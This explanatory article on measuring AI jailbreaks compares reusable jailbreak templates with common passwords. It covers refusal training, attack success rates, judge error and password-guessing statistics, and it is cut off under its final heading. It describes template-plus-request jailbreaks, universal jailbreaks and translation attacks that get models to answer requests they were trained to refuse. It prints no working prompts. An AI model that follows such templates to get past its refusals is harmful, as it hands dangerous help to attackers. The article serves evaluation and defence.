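# Reusable jailbreak prompts and what average safety scores hide: a comparison with common passwords

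## Common passwords, shared jailbreaks and the trouble with averages

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI chat model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks work for only one request. Others are templates that keep the same wording and take a different harmful question each time, and people post them on forums and websites where anyone can copy them. Developers and outside researchers test a model by running many jailbreaks against it, and they often report the results as a single average success rate.

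Even when the typical password is strong, a few passwords are so popular that an attacker who tries only those on every account of a large service can get into a predictable share of the accounts. Average password strength doesn't reveal this risk. Shared jailbreaks may follow the same pattern, with a few well-known prompts succeeding far more often than average.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

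A language model is first trained to continue text, and at that stage it is about as likely to continue a harmful text as a harmless one. Developers add refusal later. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI does this in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a safety-related prompt together with the company's written policy, records the reasoning and the answer, and discards the unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt without the policy. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, scoring models grade them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

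How safely a model answers depends a good deal on what its training rewards. OpenAI used to reward models for choosing correctly between complying and refusing, which tied their behaviour to how a prompt looked. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness with two wordings of a question about igniting pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutral wording in full but refused the slightly more suspicious one, although both asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI graded the answer instead, giving it a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and a reward of h × s. A very helpful answer that plainly breaks the policy gets 0.9 × 0 = 0, while a safe one that offers only general advice might get 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In a controlled comparison, this method made answers to ambiguous questions safer and left answers to openly malicious ones about as safe as before.

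Neither kind of reward gives the model a rule it cannot break. Training changes how likely a harmful answer is, and rewording the prompt can reverse that change. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training refusal on three open models. They wanted refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, leaves general ability intact, and responds to small corrections, but no method achieved all three.

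Companies therefore add further safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, lists classifiers (separate programs that flag harmful exchanges) and later review of suspicious use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives jailbreak figures for the model without these safeguards, so a jailbreak that succeeds in such a test may still fail against the product.

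### Template and request

A reusable jailbreak has two parts, a template and the request that goes into it. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, call these the "exploit" and the "payload", terms borrowed from computer security. On JailbreakChat, a website that collected templates in 2023 and let users vote on them, a template typically ended in a placeholder. The user replaced the placeholder with a question and changed nothing else. Using a template takes no skill or patience, even though writing one may, which is why the comparison with passwords is plausible at all.

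Many of the texts that circulate as "jailbreaks" are not reusable templates. Piet and colleagues examined 2,674 texts from an earlier collection and found 866 templates with no request filled in and another 72 that already contained one. The rest included long role-plays written to obtain one particular kind of content, harmful questions with no jailbreak around them, and instructions to other users. A count of "jailbreaks in circulation" that includes all of these will overstate how varied the working templates are.

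A template that works on many requests is called a universal jailbreak, but definitions differ. Piet and colleagues mean a text that can get around the model's training for any request. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines its most worrying category as jailbreaks that extract detailed and accurate information for the majority of questions within a domain. A template that got detailed, accurate answers to 60% of dangerous chemistry questions would meet only Anthropic's definition.

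### From many attempts to one number

Researchers usually test jailbreaks by putting each request into each template, sending the result to the model, and passing the response to a judge, which may be a person, a word filter or another model. The judge marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share marked as successes.

In *Do Anything Now*, an early large study, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 kinds of forbidden use, and picked 55 jailbreak templates from the main families then in circulation. They put each question into each template five times, for 107,250 attempts per model, or 1,950 per template. On GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the templates had an average attack success rate of 0.685, and the best one reached 0.998.

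The average of 0.685 combines a large group of very effective templates with a smaller group of poor ones. Thirty-seven templates had an ASR above 0.8, including fifteen above 0.95. Given that average, the remaining eighteen templates can have averaged no more than about 0.32. An attacker free to choose would have had no reason to pick from the poor ones.

Templates do not account for all of the 0.685, either. Shen and colleagues also sent the questions without a template, and GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the time. The models readily answered some of the "forbidden" questions, for instance on political campaigning. For a few of these, adding a template made an answer less likely, because the model stayed in the character the template assigned and refused the question as off-topic.

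The measured attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how responses are graded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three open models and graded the results in three ways. For attacks that translate the request into a language rare in training data, the ASR was 96.0% by keyword matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a scoring model. Keyword matching counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The scoring model, the strictest of the three for this attack, checks for a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero. Any other response scores (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8 and must exceed 0.5 to count as a success, so two ratings of 3 are not enough. On one of the target models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated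 the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't guarantee accuracy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four commonly used judge models with human labels on 6,642 responses and found them, on average, "only slightly better than a random coin-flip". An automated judge had already marked every response in the sample as harmful. This excluded the obvious refusals and made the sample harder to judge, but the remaining responses are the ones that determine an ASR.

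Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic of judge error for a test with one attempt per request. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Then:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a true ASR of 50% is measured as 47.5%, which is close enough. But a true ASR of 2% is measured as 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. False positives therefore distort the measured ASR most when a model is well defended, so measuring a low ASR on a recent model requires a better judge than measuring a high ASR on an old one. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested two Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, addressed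 this by sending every apparent success to a panel of three judge models that decided by majority vote.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many studies calculate "attack success rate" as the share of requests that were answered in at least one of several attempts, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. This rate rises with the number of attempts, so it is not comparable with a rate from single attempts.

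### Heavy tails, and two things called a tail

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few items are very common and many are rare. The invented counts below describe a service with 1,000 accounts that use 795 different passwords.

| Password's rank by popularity | Accounts using each one | Accounts in this row | Running share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 7.5% |
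| 3 | 15 | 15 | 9.0% |
| 4 to 10 | 5 | 35 | 12.5% |
| 11 to 100 | 2 | 180 | 30.5% |
| 101 to 795 | 1 | 695 | 100% |

The average password in the table has 1.26 users, and almost 70% of owners have one that nobody else picked. But an attacker who tries the ten most common passwords on every account opens 125 accounts. If all 1,000 owners had chosen different passwords, trying ten passwords would have opened at most ten accounts. The table would also describe jailbreaks if each password were a jailbreak template and each account were an attacker's attempt. A template's popularity is the share of attempts that use it.

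The word "tail" has two meanings here. In a popularity ranking, the long tail is the hundreds of items at the bottom that hardly anyone uses. In discussions of risk, the tail is the part of a distribution with the worst outcomes. This second kind is called the weakest tail here, and it consists of the accounts with the most common passwords or the templates with the highest ASR. For passwords, the two tails are at opposite ends of the popularity ranking. Guessers try popular passwords first, so popularity itself makes a password weak. The weakest tail is therefore the top few rows, and the rare passwords at the bottom are safer.

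Templates have no such built-in link. Attackers choose templates, whereas victims choose passwords, so a template's popularity depends on attackers, while its ASR depends on the model. The two could still rise together. JailbreakChat's users voted for templates that worked, and Piet and colleagues assume in their simulation, without having observed novices, that novices pick a template with a probability proportional to its net votes. But developers can read the same websites. OpenAI retests its models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, and the most widely shared family in the data of Shen and colleagues stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly, they suggest, because the developers had kept patching against it. A popular template may be in the weakest tail one month and useless the next. Researchers therefore need to measure whether the most common templates lie in the weakest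 tail, as the most common passwords do.

### Four questions

The comparison with passwords comes down to four questions, each of which can have the answer no:

1. Do attackers concentrate on a few templates?
2. Do those templates work on most harmful requests?
3. Do they work on most models?
4. Does the average ASR conceal this?

Blocking a short list of jailbreak templates helps a defender most when attackers rely on the same few. If attackers use thousands of unrelated templates, blocking ten achieves little, even if those ten are highly effective. The benefit also depends on whether near-copies of a template count as one item or many, which is rarely an issue with passwords.

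The analogy with passwords is weakest when it comes to the range of requests a jailbreak template works on. A correct password opens the whole account, but a template may get mild requests answered while dangerous ones are still refused, and then it matters less that the template is widely known. A template written for one company's model also may not work on another's, which was trained differently. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions and ranked them by what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker.

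Some of these ideas have begun to enter industry practice. Anthropic has noted that there is no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity, and Quartz (2026) reported that the company is developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The framework would score a jailbreak on what capability it unlocks, how broad that gain is, how easily it can be weaponized and how easily people can discover it. Breadth is similar to reach across requests. Discoverability is relevant to concentration, though a template that is easy to find may not be widely used.

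An average refusal rate doesn't show whether some jailbreak templates work far more often than others. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the tests had used 200 templates equally often and every request not refused was a success, giving an average attack success rate (ASR) of 8.5%. Each template might work on 8.5% of requests, so an attacker who copied any one of them would get answers to about one request in twelve. The same average would result if 17 templates worked on every request and the other 183 on none, but then an attacker who knew one of the 17 would get an answer every time. Telling these cases apart requires the ASR of each template, and estimating how many people the second case might affect requires a record of which templates attackers actually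 use.

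## What password data show about common choices

Attackers have leaked whole lists of real passwords, so researchers can count how many people chose each one. The best-known list dates from 2009, when an attacker broke into RockYou, a maker of applications for social networking sites, and posted its users' passwords in readable form. Bonneau (2012), in *Guessing human-chosen secrets*, a talk about doctoral research at the University of Cambridge, listed the ten most common. Of 32,603,388 users, 290,729 (0.89%) had chosen 123456. The top ten, which also include 12345, password, iloveyou and princess, account for 669,126 users, or 2.05%.

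An attacker who knows the ten passwords and can make ten attempts per account will open any account that uses one of them, but will fail on about 98 accounts in 100. The attacker becomes nearly certain to open at least one account only by trying many. If users choose independently and in RockYou's proportions, the chance is 87% with 100 accounts and above 99.99% with 500. With a million accounts, the attacker can expect to open about 20,500, give or take a few hundred.

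### How to measure guessing difficulty

An online attacker types guesses into a login page and usually has only a few before the service locks the account. An offline attacker has stolen a file of hashed (scrambled) passwords and can test guesses against it for as long as computing power and money allow. One number can't describe both situations, so *The science of guessing* (Bonneau, 2012) sets out a family of measures. They all assume an attacker who knows exactly how popular each password is and tries the most popular first.

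A test that relies on attackers' current tools can badly underestimate the danger. *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (Blocki and Liu, 2021) compares the best cracking programs with a hypothetical attacker who, unlike real ones, knows the popularity of every password. On a leaked list from 000webhost, no program opened more than 14% of accounts with 8.4 million guesses per account, while the fully informed attacker would have opened at least 39%.

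Let p₁ be the share of users with the most common password, p₂ the share with the second most common, and so on. All logarithms are base 2.

- Shannon entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, summed over all passwords. It measures the average uncertainty about a user's password.
- Mean guesswork is Σ i × pᵢ, also summed over all passwords. It is the average number of guesses an attacker needs per account if the attacker never gives up.
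- Min-entropy is −log₂ p₁. It depends only on the most common password.
- The top-β success rate, λ(β) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pᵦ, is the share of accounts that β guesses per account will open.
- The α-work-factor, μ(α), is the smallest number of guesses per account that opens at least a share α of accounts.
- The α-guesswork, G(α), is the average number of guesses per account in that same attack, allowing for the fact that the attacker stops guessing at an account once it opens.

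The formula for α-guesswork has one part for the accounts that stay shut and another for those that open. Write λ for the share of accounts that μ(α) guesses actually open, which may be slightly more than α. Then:

G(α) = (1 − λ) × μ(α) + Σ i × pᵢ, summed from i = 1 to μ(α)

To make the measures comparable, Bonneau converts them into bits. He finds the number M for which the same attack would do equally well against M equally common passwords, then takes log₂ M, so each extra bit doubles M. Against M equally common passwords, β guesses open a share β/M of accounts, so the top-β success rate λ(β) converts to log₂(β / λ(β)). For RockYou's top ten passwords, this is log₂(10 / 0.0205), or 8.9 bits, so ten guesses do as well against RockYou as against about 490 equally common passwords. For a single guess, the figure is 6.8 bits, or about 112 equally common passwords.

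The α-work-factor converts the same way, to log₂(μ(α) / λ). The conversion for α-guesswork is log₂(2G(α) / λ − 1) − log₂(2 − λ). The last term ensures that a set of equally common passwords gets the same score whatever share of accounts the attacker wants.

The invented service with 1,000 accounts and 795 different passwords shows how far apart the measures can be:

| Measure | Result | In bits |
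|---|---|---|
| Mean guesswork | 322 guesses | 9.3 |
| Shannon entropy | | 9.2 |
| α-work-factor for half of accounts | 295 guesses | 9.2 |
| α-guesswork for half of accounts | 196 guesses | 9.0 |
| Top-10 success rate | 12.5% of accounts | 6.3 |
| Min-entropy | 5% of accounts | 4.3 |

Ten guesses open 125 accounts, but an administrator who knew only that the entropy was 9.2 bits would expect them to open 16 or 17, because that entropy corresponds to about 600 equally common passwords.

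### Why entropy and mean guesswork mislead

Shannon entropy can greatly overstate how hard passwords are to guess. It is close to the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a password when each question can be about a whole set, such as "is it one of these thousand?", but a login page accepts only one password at a time. Suppose half of all users chose the same password and the other half drew theirs at random from 2^100 possibilities. The entropy would be 51 bits, which would normally put the passwords out of an attacker's reach, yet trying the shared password once on each account would open half of them. In the dissertation behind the Münster talk, Bonneau proves that if an attacker aims to break into any given share of accounts less than all of them, entropy can exceed the real difficulty by any number of bits.

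Mean guesswork counts individual guesses, but a few users can dominate it. At least twenty people on the RockYou list, more than one user in 2^21, had passwords that look like random 128-bit numbers, perhaps generated by a program. Finding such a number takes more than 2^127 guesses on average, so even if every other password on the list were guessed immediately, mean guesswork would still exceed 2^127 / 2^21 = 2^106, or about 8 followed by 31 zeros. Nobody would make that many guesses, and the high average does not protect people whose password is 123456.

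Partial measures such as α-guesswork avoid the problem by allowing for an attacker who gives up on the hardest accounts, but they still depend on what share of accounts the attacker wants to open. Bonneau proves that opening 50% of accounts can be harder than opening 1% by any number of bits, so he recommends plotting difficulty against every possible share. When a single figure is needed, he suggests a benchmark of ten guesses per account for online attacks and half of all accounts for offline ones.

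These objections mattered in practice because the US standards agency NIST had based a guideline for password policies on entropy. It assigned a password 4 bits for the first character, 2 bits for each of the next seven and 1.5 bits for each of the next twelve, with bonuses for some further requirements. A policy that required at least seven characters therefore scored 16 bits, as if users chose among 65,536 equally likely passwords. The guideline's lower security level allowed a 1 in 1,024 chance of a successful attack, so a service with this policy could permit 65,536 / 1,024 = 64 guesses.

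Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, checked the prediction on the RockYou password list. They shuffled the list, ranked passwords by popularity among five million users, and tested the ranking on a separate million. To imitate policies with different minimum lengths, they kept only the passwords that met each minimum.

| Minimum length | Entropy score | Guesses allowed | Predicted success | Actual success |
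|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 characters | 16 bits | 64 | 0.1% | 3.21% |
| 8 characters | 18 bits | 256 | 0.1% | 6.04% |
| 9 characters | 19.5 bits | 724 | 0.1% | 7.19% |
| 10 characters | 21 bits | 2,048 | 0.1% | 7.12% |

The attack succeeded more than thirty times as often as the guideline allowed, and the policies that scored higher mostly did worse. The guideline let services with a longer minimum length accept more guesses, but the longer minimum didn't make popular passwords rare enough to justify the extra guesses. Four guesses opened nearly 1% of the accounts whose passwords had seven or more characters.

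The guideline also erred in the other direction, by overestimating how many accounts a longer attack would open. With 16 bits of evenly spread uncertainty, 50,000 guesses would have opened about three quarters of the accounts, but in the test they opened a little over a quarter. The entropy estimate overstated the strength of common passwords and understated that of rare ones. RockYou had no uniform password policy, so people who chose long passwords there may have been more careful than people who are required to use them. If so, the real success rates under such rules would be even higher than in the test.

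### Seventy million Yahoo! users

Leaked lists can contain fake or abandoned accounts and rarely include information about who chose which password, so Bonneau collected data with the cooperation of Yahoo!, which used one login system for all its services. For 48 hours in May 2011, a program in front of some of the login servers recorded the passwords of 69,301,337 users without storing any of them in readable form.

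The program added the same long secret number to every password and hashed the result. Identical passwords gave identical hashes, so the counts stayed exact. Yahoo! and Bonneau destroyed the number before the analysis began, so nobody could test guesses against the hashes after that. The program also kept separate tallies for 328 groups of users, such as women or people who had changed their password, instead of a record for each person. This made it impossible to identify anyone by an unusual combination of traits.

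The most common password belonged to 1.08% of users, a min-entropy of 6.5 bits. An online attacker limited to ten guesses per account would open about 1.8% of accounts. This is a resistance of 9.1 bits, the same as if users chose at random from about 550 equally common passwords. Bonneau's rule of thumb rounds these figures to 10 bits and "around 1%", which slightly understates the attacker's success. An offline attacker trying to break half of all accounts would face much greater resistance, at 21.6 bits, equivalent to about 3.2 million equally common passwords.

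Resistance to ten guesses was similar on other lists, at 8.9 bits for RockYou and 9.8 bits for a leak from the game Battlefield Heroes. Groups of Yahoo! users ranged from 7.5 to 10.9 bits, so ten guesses would open about 5.5% of accounts in the weakest group and 0.5% in the strongest. Users who had changed their password at least five times were the strongest against ten guesses, and Indonesian speakers were among the weakest, but every group had some popular passwords. These users chose their passwords under very few restrictions, and the data are from 2011, so the exact shares may not hold for a service with stricter rules today.

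The share of the most common passwords is also the easiest part of the distribution to measure. If a password appears f times in a random sample, the typical relative error in its estimated share is about 1/√f. A sample of about 16,000 users was enough to estimate Yahoo!'s min-entropy to within a tenth of a bit. Rare passwords were harder to measure. Even among 69 million users, 42.5% had a password that nobody else in the sample used, and a larger sample would have kept revealing new ones. Estimates of entropy and mean guesswork kept rising as the sample grew and did not converge.

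The same arithmetic would apply to jailbreak templates, although a random sample of attempts would be hard to get. If one template accounted for 1% of real attempts, a random sample of 10,000 would contain it about 100 times, enough to estimate its share to within roughly 10% of the true value.

### Do passwords follow Zipf's law?

Researchers can't get the figure for half of all accounts by counting alone, because it depends on passwords too rare to measure in a sample. They have to make an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and many have used Zipf's law, which describes word frequencies in ordinary language. Under this law, the share of the item at rank r is proportional to 1/r^s, where s is a constant. If passwords followed the law, researchers could estimate its constants from a sample and calculate how many accounts an attacker could break into after any number of guesses.

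In *Investigating the Distribution of Password Choices*, Malone and Maher (2018) tested Zipf's law on four leaked lists, with between 1,795 and 32.6 million users each. They judged it a reasonable model, and its predictions for measures such as mean guesswork were within a factor of two. But a statistical test rejected an exact Zipf distribution for three of the four lists, including RockYou, which departs from the law at the top of the list. Their best estimate of s for RockYou is 0.79, which implies that the second most common password should have 58% as many users as 123456, but it has 27%.

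A stronger case for the law comes from Blocki, Harsha and Zhou (2020), in *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking*. They used a version that Wang and Wang had proposed, which applies the formula to the running total instead of to each password:

λ(t) = y × t^r

Here t is the number of guesses, and y and r are constants. For the Yahoo! data they found y = 0.0211 and r = 0.2166, with an R² of 0.954, where 1 is a perfect fit. They called this the strongest evidence to date that Zipf's law describes passwords, but acknowledged that nobody can confirm it for the rarest ones. They calculated that if the law held for every password, an attacker who had stolen Yahoo!'s hashed passwords would find it profitable to crack them all. Without assuming the law, they could show only that the attacker would crack at least 51%.

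The formula fits much less well for the most common passwords, which matter most to an online attacker. It gives a success rate of y, or 2.1%, with one guess and 3.5% with ten. Both are about twice the shares that Bonneau counted, 1.08% and 1.8%. A curve can fit millions of ranks closely and still be badly wrong about the first ten, because ten points hardly affect the overall fit.

Bonneau had other doubts about such power laws. The estimated exponent, in an equivalent form of the law, fell from 4.21 for a sample of 100,000 users to 2.99 for all 69 million. A power law also needs a smallest possible password probability, and there was no sensible way to choose one. The constants in the running-total version also change with sample size. Blocki and colleagues got a y of 0.0095 from 15 million Yahoo! users and 0.0211 from all 69 million. They expect the values to settle in large samples, but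 y was still rising between 60 million users and the full set.

Blocki and Liu later calculated limits on an attacker's success without assuming that password popularity follows a particular distribution. The running-total formula stayed within those limits for three of five password lists, but not for Yahoo! or RockYou. It predicted that an attacker making 134 million guesses per account would open at least 98% of Yahoo! accounts, but the true figure is at most 86%. Zipf's law therefore describes fairly well how quickly popularity falls through the middle of the ranking, but it describes both ends poorly.

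Bonneau extended the Yahoo! data with a more flexible curve, which a statistical test also rejected as an exact description. Its estimates still agreed to within one bit whether he fitted it to half a million users or to all of them. The figures for half of all accounts are therefore reasonable for comparing groups, but less reliable than the figures for ten guesses, which come from direct counts.

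### One list for many kinds of users

An attacker needs to know which passwords are common among the targets, but for Yahoo! users a general list was nearly good enough. For each of eleven languages, Bonneau compared the 1,000 most common passwords among its users with the 1,000 most common overall. The overall list did worst against Portuguese speakers, opening 5.1% of their accounts, while their own list opened 11.1%, or 2.2 times as many. Against English speakers it did almost as well as their own list, as expected, since they made up four fifths of the users.

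Using the wrong language's list reduced success more. The largest drop was by a factor of 4.8, when Bonneau tried the Vietnamese list on French speakers. Even then, the list opened 2.1% of accounts, because some passwords are popular everywhere. In every group he examined, the most common password overall had a share of at least 0.14%, and eight passwords each had at least 0.01%. Bonneau couldn't read them, but suspected that they were strings of digits, which work in any language.

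These groups all used the same company's services, and passwords can differ more between websites. Malone and Maher found dublin, munster and the site's own name among the top ten passwords at an Irish computing site. When they attacked one site's users with 1,000 passwords from another, the number of users whose passwords they guessed varied almost tenfold depending on which list they used. After the first few dozen guesses, large lists did better than small ones. The million most common RockYou passwords included the passwords of close to 40% of users on each of the other lists.

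### A sign-up form that helped the wrong part of the distribution

Yahoo! had used two standard sign-up forms, and Bonneau could compare the people who joined through each. One form set no minimum password length and gave no advice. The other required at least six characters and showed a graphical strength indicator. The table also includes people who had used Yahoo!'s retail service and so had stored a payment card.

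| Users | Number | One guess | Ten guesses | Accounts that ten guesses open | Half of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 69.3 million | 6.5 bits | 9.1 bits | 1.8% | 21.6 bits |
| Form without requirements | 20.4 million | 6.6 bits | 9.2 bits | 1.7% | 20.7 bits |
| Form with six-character minimum and strength indicator | 13.3 million | 6.5 bits | 9.0 bits | 1.95% | 21.6 bits |
| Retail users | 2.1 million | 8.8 bits | 10.5 bits | 0.7% | 21.4 bits |

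The stricter form increased offline resistance, measured by the work needed to break half of the accounts, by 0.9 bits, so an attacker would need nearly twice as much work. Online resistance, measured against ten guesses, was 0.2 bits lower. Bonneau considered this decrease negligible and concluded that the form had almost no effect on security against online guessing.

Blocki and Liu later reanalyzed the data to check whether the online difference was real. For a given number of guesses, they calculated a range that should contain the true success rate with 98% confidence. With eight guesses, an attacker would get into between 1.39% and 1.61% of accounts from the form without requirements, and between 1.65% and 1.88% of accounts from the stricter form. The ranges don't overlap, so accounts from the stricter form really were slightly more exposed to an attacker with very few guesses. Between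 256 and 524,288 guesses, passwords from the stricter form were harder to guess.

A minimum length can have this effect if it rules out many uncommon passwords but few of the most common. A six-character minimum would have stopped people from choosing 12345 but not 123456. In their work on other password rules, Blocki and Liu assume that a user whose first choice breaks a rule keeps picking passwords in the same way until one complies. Every password that is still allowed then becomes more common, including the most popular one. This would explain the Yahoo! result, but the data can't confirm it because they contain no readable passwords.

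Yahoo! didn't assign people to the forms at random, and accounts of different ages may differ for other reasons. The length rule and the strength indicator also came together, so nobody can separate their effects. Still, the comparison shows that the passwords from one form could be better by the offline measure but slightly worse by the online one.

The same reversal appears between men's and women's passwords, although no policy was involved. Blocki and Liu calculate that an attacker with 32 guesses per account would open at least 2.8% of men's accounts and at most 2.3% of women's. With 131,072 guesses, the attacker would open at most 30.1% of men's accounts and at least 32.2% of women's. Men were more likely to pick one of the very common passwords, but the rest of their choices were harder to guess.

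Retail users differed from the average in the opposite way from users of the stricter form. Ten guesses would open 0.7% of their accounts, compared with 1.8% overall. Bonneau describes this improvement in guessing resistance as about 2 bits, although his table shows 1.4 bits for ten guesses and 2.3 for one. He could not distinguish retail users from everyone else in how well their passwords would resist an attacker trying to open half of the accounts. Bonneau interprets this as evidence that having a payment card on file nudges people away from the very worst passwords but does little more. Alternatively, people who shopped online in 2011 may already have been more careful, in which case the card changed nothing.

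## When an average misstates the danger

A password that 1% of users choose opens 1% of accounts, so its popularity is also its success rate. A jailbreak template's popularity among attackers is separate from its attack success rate (ASR) on a given model. An average ASR counts every template equally, regardless of how many attackers use it, so it can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is in practice.

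### Where templates differ from passwords

The attacker in Bonneau's model has to guess what each victim chose, whereas someone who uses a jailbreak template can copy text that has already been posted. Popularity therefore makes a password easier to guess, but it only increases the number of people who use a jailbreak. It doesn't matter how many people try a template that never works on a model. But if a template always works, the model has a serious flaw even when only one person knows the template, though the harm is then limited to what that person does.

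A password guess is also either right or wrong, whereas a template works on some requests and some models. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate depends not only on the model but also on the method of attack, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling. The model matters just as much. Nguyen and colleagues tried an attack that rewords requests persuasively, and it succeeded on 22% of requests with Llama 2, 36% with Qwen3 and 100% with Vicuna, according to their scoring model, which rates how specific and convincing a response is.

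Success rates for jailbreak templates also can't simply be added together, as those for password guesses can. Each account has only one password, so the share of accounts that ten different guesses open is the sum of the shares that each guess opens, but two templates can work on the same request. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested an attack in which one AI model words the prompts meant to get past another. They gave the attacking model three alternative sets of instructions and tried each on 100 requests to Mistral-7B, a small open model. With one round per request, the three versions succeeded on 19, 17 and 24 requests. Together they could have succeeded on as few as 24 requests, if the successes overlapped completely, or as many as 60, if they didn't overlap at all. They succeeded on 48, about what one would expect if the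 three succeeded independently. This combined figure, called union coverage, can't be calculated from the three success rates alone.

### Popularity and success as separate numbers

Suppose n templates are in circulation. Let sᵢ be the ASR of template i on a particular model, with a fixed set of requests and a fixed judge. Let qᵢ be its popularity, the share of real attempts that use it, so that all the q's add up to 1. Then:

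- Average ASR is s̄ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.
- Popularity-weighted ASR is W = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + qₙsₙ.
- Best-template ASR is the largest of the s's.

Passwords are the special case in which sᵢ equals qᵢ, if attackers try each password as often as users choose it. On the invented service with 1,000 accounts and 795 passwords, a guess picked at random from the list of passwords opens an account 0.13% of the time. A guess picked in proportion to popularity works 0.46% of the time, and the most common password works 5% of the time.

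Software engineers have long used weights like these. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes the "operational profile", the probability of each kind of demand on a program in actual use. Multiplying each probability by the chance that the program fails on that kind of demand, then adding the results, gives the failure rate users will experience.

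The weights matter because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A count of jailbreak templates that no longer work has the same flaw if the developer doesn't report how many people used them.

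### The covariance identity

The difference between the popularity-weighted ASR and the average depends on whether the popular templates are also the successful ones. To see this, take each template's popularity minus the mean popularity, 1/n, and multiply it by the template's ASR minus the mean ASR, s̄. Adding up these products gives:

Σ (qᵢ − 1/n)(sᵢ − s̄) = Σ qᵢsᵢ − s̄ Σ qᵢ − (1/n) Σ sᵢ + s̄

The first sum on the right is W. The q's add up to 1, so the next term is −s̄, and the one after that is also −s̄. With the final s̄, the right-hand side comes to W − s̄. The left-hand side is n times the covariance of q and s, since covariance is the average of such products. Therefore:

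W = s̄ + n × cov(q, s)

Economists use the same identity to study productivity. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, split an industry's productivity into the plain mean across firms and a covariance between productivity and market share. An industry of mostly poor firms can still be productive if the few good ones make most of the sales. (Their formula has no n because they don't divide the covariance by the number of firms.)

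Covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so the average is accurate for real attacks if attackers use all templates equally often, all templates work equally well, or popularity and success are uncorrelated. Only measurements of real templates can show how much popularity and success vary and how strongly they are correlated.

The set of templates also changes. Melitz and Polanec extend the method to firms that enter or leave a market, and their formula for the effect of new firms applies directly to new templates. Suppose the existing templates have a popularity-weighted ASR of 5%. A new template then appears that works on 80% of requests and soon accounts for 20% of attempts. If the others keep their relative popularity, the field rate rises by 0.20 × (80 − 5) = 15 percentage points, to 20%. A developer who reran last month's tests would see no change, because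 those tests don't include the new template.

### Three invented models

Each model below faces 100 templates. The same popular template accounts for 30% of attempts on each model, and the remaining 70% are split equally among the other 99.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of the popular template | 5% | 98% | 0% |
| ASR of each other template | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| Average ASR | 5% | 1.97% | 9.9% |
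| Popularity-weighted ASR | 5% | 30.1% | 7% |
| Best-template ASR | 5% | 98% | 10% |

Of the first two models, B looks safer by average ASR, at (98 + 99 × 1) / 100 = 1.97% against 5% for A. But its popularity-weighted ASR is 0.30 × 98 + 0.70 × 1 = 30.1%. Out of 10,000 real attempts, about 500 would succeed against A and about 3,010 against B, compared with the 197 expected from B's average ASR. The covariance term accounts for the 28.1-point difference between B's two rates, and nearly all of it comes from the one popular template.

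The ranking can change even when the template is less popular than this. The two models are equally exposed when B's best template accounts for (5 − 1) / (98 − 1), or about 4.1%, of attempts. Above that share, B is more dangerous in the hands of a typical attacker.

Model C shows the opposite error. Its developer has fully blocked the popular template, but many attackers haven't noticed and keep using it. The other templates still succeed 10% of the time. The average of 9.9% overstates the field rate, which is 0.70 × 10% = 7%. The covariance is negative because the most popular template is also the least effective.

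The 7% rate may not last. Attackers who get only refusals will probably try something else, and if they spread out evenly over the other 99 templates, the rate rises to 10%. Templates gain or lose popularity depending on how well they work, with some delay, so a popularity-weighted ASR can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

### Random prompts, typical attackers and attackers who search

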